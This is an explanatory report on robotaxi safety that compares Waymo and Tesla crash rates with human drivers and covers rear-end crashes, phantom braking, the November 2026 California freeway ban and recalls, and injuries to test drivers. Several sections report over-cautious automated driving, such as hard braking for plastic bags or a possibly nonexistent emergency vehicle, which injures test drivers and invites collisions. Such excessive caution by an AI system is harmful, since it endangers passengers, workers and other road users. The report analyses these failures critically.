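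Waymo's own comparison covers crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. The company raises the human injury rate to allow for the third or so of injury crashes that people do not report, and adjusts all the human rates for the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. The latest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The rates below are per million miles, and the human rates exclude freeways:

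| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS: crash a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| IIHS: injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and the latest covers 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues report that an earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found a 55% reduction.

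The choice of human benchmark can affect the estimated reduction in crashes more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The lower figure covers a much wider area that includes Oakland, and it isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 0.67, which is 47% below even the lower benchmark. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that people often don't report. The evidence for a large reduction is therefore strong, but the reduction's exact size is uncertain.

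Some of the reduction in injuries occurred because there were fewer people in the Waymo vehicles. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 had nobody inside. The rates for human drivers also include people who were drunk or distracted, so they reflect average driving rather than how well a sober, attentive person can drive.

Neither comparison is strong evidence about deaths alone. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. At that rate, Waymo would still have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

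Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe than it is. Crashes involving Waymo's vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the company's crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Tesla's early record in Austin looks much worse. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash every 57,000 miles, over roughly 800,000 miles of paid trips. That is about 14 crashes, or 17.5 per million miles. Some may have been very minor, and if people would have reported only 22% of them, as Teoh and colleagues found for AVs in general, the rate would be about 3.9, close to the human one. The real share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts in June 2025. Outsiders can't tell from the reports,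 because Tesla redacts almost everything important, including what happened, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

### Who runs into whom

Every rear-end crash between two cars has one driver who runs into the other. Across all human drivers, the rate of hitting someone from behind is therefore the same as the rate of getting hit. For Waymo's driverless vehicles, Teoh and colleagues found very different rates:

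| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

Waymo's vehicles almost never ran into the car in front. Other drivers ran into Waymo's vehicles 40% less often than they run into each other, although the uncertainty interval narrowly includes no difference. The figure for cyclists is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Waymo's larger dataset is more reassuring, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists compared with the 65 expected at the human rate.

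The larger dataset also shows that rear-end crashes have fallen least. Waymo's vehicles were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, 48% fewer than expected at the human rate. They were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than expected. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The share is high because other kinds of crash have become so rare, not because people run into AVs more often than into each other.

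Understanding AI reviewed the 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in half of those 48, moving in 13, and giving way to a pedestrian or vehicle in another six. One of the 48 was fatal. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him.

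### Why fault does not settle the cause

The driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end crash, because drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop. At-fault scoring in simulation mostly works the same way. But whether a careless driver crashes can depend on what the AV does.

Suppose a driver follows 15 metres behind an AV, both are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 8 metres per second squared. If the AV slows at 3 metres per second squared, the driver stops well behind it. If the AV brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a plastic bag, the driver hits the AV at about 11 metres per second (39 km/h). The driver would be at fault for following too closely, but gentler braking by the AV would have prevented the crash. The problem is worse if, as some road data suggest, people leave smaller gaps around AVs.

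Teoh and colleagues examined reports of 53 rear-end crashes involving AVs from several companies. The AV ran into another vehicle in only three, but they judged that it was or might have been the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, the AV may have been mainly responsible even though it did not run into the other vehicle. They based these judgements on accounts written by the companies themselves.

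Those accounts often leave out what the AV did just before the crash. A report that an AV was stopped at a traffic light does not show whether it had been waiting for ten seconds or had just braked hard for an amber light. Understanding AI identified two cases of possible phantom braking, which means braking for something that isn't there. In one, a Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. To find out how much sudden stops contribute to crashes, researchers would need records of the AV's braking before each crash and of how often it brakes equally hard without a crash.

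Other evidence shows that AVs stop needlessly, but not how many crashes this causes. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) describes University of California, Irvine research that found AVs often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 after its vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcyclists ran into the backs of them. Sudden stops are probably not a very common cause of crashes, though, because people appear to run into Waymo's vehicles less often than into each other.

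An AV can also contribute to a crash without touching another vehicle. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres beyond the slip road. Four vehicles passed it safely in the next two minutes. A fifth pulled out and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

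Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out that crash because it counts only crashes in which something hits the Waymo vehicle. Waymo reasonably argues that police databases also leave out vehicles that nothing hit, so including them for Waymo alone would make its crash rate look too high. But the comparison therefore misses one of the main ways excessive caution can injure people.

### When people will not let the vehicle leave

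An AV that will not drive towards a person can keep that person safe but frighten its passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo for six minutes, punching its windows and shouting at its three passengers for "giving money to a robot". SFist, summarising a report in the *New York Times*, says the passengers called Waymo's support staff, who told them to stay inside, and that nobody took control of the car remotely. The car drove off when the man stepped far enough away.

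The man was hostile, and some drivers are too. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo and, when the Waymo stopped, reversed into it twice.

A human taxi driver might have escaped the San Francisco attack by edging forward or reversing, at some risk of injuring the man or a bystander. But SFist also describes a passenger in Los Angeles who said he felt safer in a Waymo than he would have with a human driver. Five people on e-bikes had surrounded the car, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. He said a human driver might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet.

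After an AV hits someone, it has to detect what is under it to determine whether it should move. In 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of an AV operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The AV stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Engineers cannot solve this problem with a simple rule about moving or staying still, because the first AV should have stayed where it was and the second should have moved.

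Crash reports don't show how often people block or attack AVs, because most such encounters don't involve a crash. The public learns about these encounters mainly when a passenger tells a reporter or somebody posts a video.

### When people tell the vehicle what to do

Police sometimes give drivers direct instructions. On Californian freeways, they slow traffic with a manoeuvre called a traffic break, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he encountered, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

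On 6 November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a video in which the car speeds along the left-hand lane until the patrol cars move across to block it. Workers were standing on the freeway ahead. The other drivers were not trying to teach the AV what a traffic break was, but if they were holding back, their behaviour was useful evidence that the AV should hold back too.

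A Waymo made a different mistake at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), it stopped when an officer signalled on 8 May 2026, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and hit a car that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A federal crash report from Austin appears to describe the same collision. The report, republished in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), says that the other car had entered the junction on an officer's instructions and that the Waymo was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The report says the Waymo stopped, but omits that an officer had told it to and that it then lost sight of the officer. Someone who read only this report could easily miss the failure that led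 to the recall.

Waymo's vehicles had already made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the signals ended. In both cases, the AV recognised an instruction to wait but did not keep following it. A policy given information about the recent past can end up copying its own last action, but the AV at the junction needed that information because the officer's signal was no longer in view.

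#### The freeway ban and the November recalls

Most of the failures that led to California's freeway ban involved roadworks. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and the traffic-break incident followed the next day. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV called the vehicles an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too, but kept operating on California's surface streets.

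According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the California DMV said the incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and changes that Waymo made after similar incidents in May. The freeway ban will remain until Waymo shows that its vehicles can respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA covering 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. A recall is the formal process for fixing a safety defect, and for AV software the fix is usually an over-the-air update. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*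 (2026).

The recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. These counts don't give a failure rate, because Waymo has not said how many closed lanes its vehicles encountered. Eleven failures in 1,000 closures would be a rate of 1.1%, and eleven in 100,000 would be 0.011%. Waymo linked only one collision to the hand-signal fault, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recalls. But the filing doesn't give the number of times the vehicles ignored a hidden officer without a collision.

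Case reports are better evidence about whether a fix has worked. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its vehicles could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more incidents three days later were enough to show that the restriction was incomplete. Most of the school-bus violations that NHTSA is now investigating also happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

The freeway ban is consistent with Waymo's low crash rates. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they don't count toward its crash rate, even though a car driving at speed among road workers is clearly dangerous.

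### From an incident to a software update

An autonomous vehicle's sensors record what happened, but a person or program still has to identify any mistakes. If Waymo's automated critic misclassifies traffic cones in the same way as the driving policy, it could rate a trip through a closed lane as excellent because there was no traffic or hard braking. Complaints from police, passengers and other drivers are valuable because they do not depend on how the software interprets the road.

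Waymo's June 2026 recall, which also concerned freeway construction zones, shows how the company judges such incidents. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes the recall notice. In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, Waymo's vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made changes. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June, according to NHTSA's report (2026).

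Once engineers understand a mistake, they can rebuild the encounter in simulation and vary it. For the junction where an officer directed traffic by hand, they might hide the officer for two or twenty seconds, or replace the officer with a road worker. They would also need scenes in which the officer has left and normal traffic rules apply. Otherwise, the AV could learn to wait indefinitely for a hand signal.

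Installing a fix across the fleet can take months. The collision happened on 8 May, the update began to reach vehicles in mid-September, and Waymo finished installing it on 6 November. By then, one collision had changed how thousands of vehicles behaved, which no human driver's mistake could do. But the whole fleet can also share a fault, so seven vehicles can make the same kind of mistake on one day.

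Learning a new behavior can also interfere with one learned earlier. The June recall notice attributes the Bay Area incidents partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The school-bus report mentions features designed to keep Waymo's vehicles from holding up buses, which could conflict with waiting for them. Closures also vary in appearance. The vehicles missed ramp signs in April, cones in May, and lane closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles in the autumn, so training on one kind of closure may not have prepared them for the next.

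### The people who do the teaching

The officer at the junction only wanted the AV to stop. The company's staff teach it to drive better. Annotators label recordings, for example by marking that a raised hand means "stop". Test drivers take over when the AV makes a mistake. After the freeway ban, Waymo planned to continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

Remote staff help vehicles that are already carrying passengers. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services, according to the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that new state rules require companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. An officer can therefore speak to a person if an AV doesn't recognize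 a gesture. The rules also let officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the vehicles depend on this help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven AV companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to a press release by the Witherite Law Group, a firm that represents crash victims. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether an AV that passes roadworks smoothly did so on its own or with a remote worker's help.

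AVs can also injure the test drivers who help train them. In September 2026, the news site TechCrunch published an investigation based on records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) reports that the investigation found at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving among Waymo's and Zoox's test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a Phoenix test driver who could not work for more than 150 days after the vehicle braked for no known reason.

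Zoox's drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 the company's test vehicles were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the software detected something incorrectly. The records are incomplete because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow. They also omit the hours the drivers worked and the miles they drove, so it is impossible to tell whether the job is more dangerous than driving a taxi.

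Supervising an AV carries other risks. In January 2026, a safety driver for May Mobility, another robotaxi company, fell asleep in Atlanta with a hand resting on the steering wheel. The hand kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. The driver went to hospital.

The crash rates from the IIHS and Waymo leave out injuries to test drivers because they cover only driverless trips. A sudden stop may hurt a test driver even if the driver behind brakes in time to avoid a collision. The same stop in an empty robotaxi might leave no injury record or crash report.
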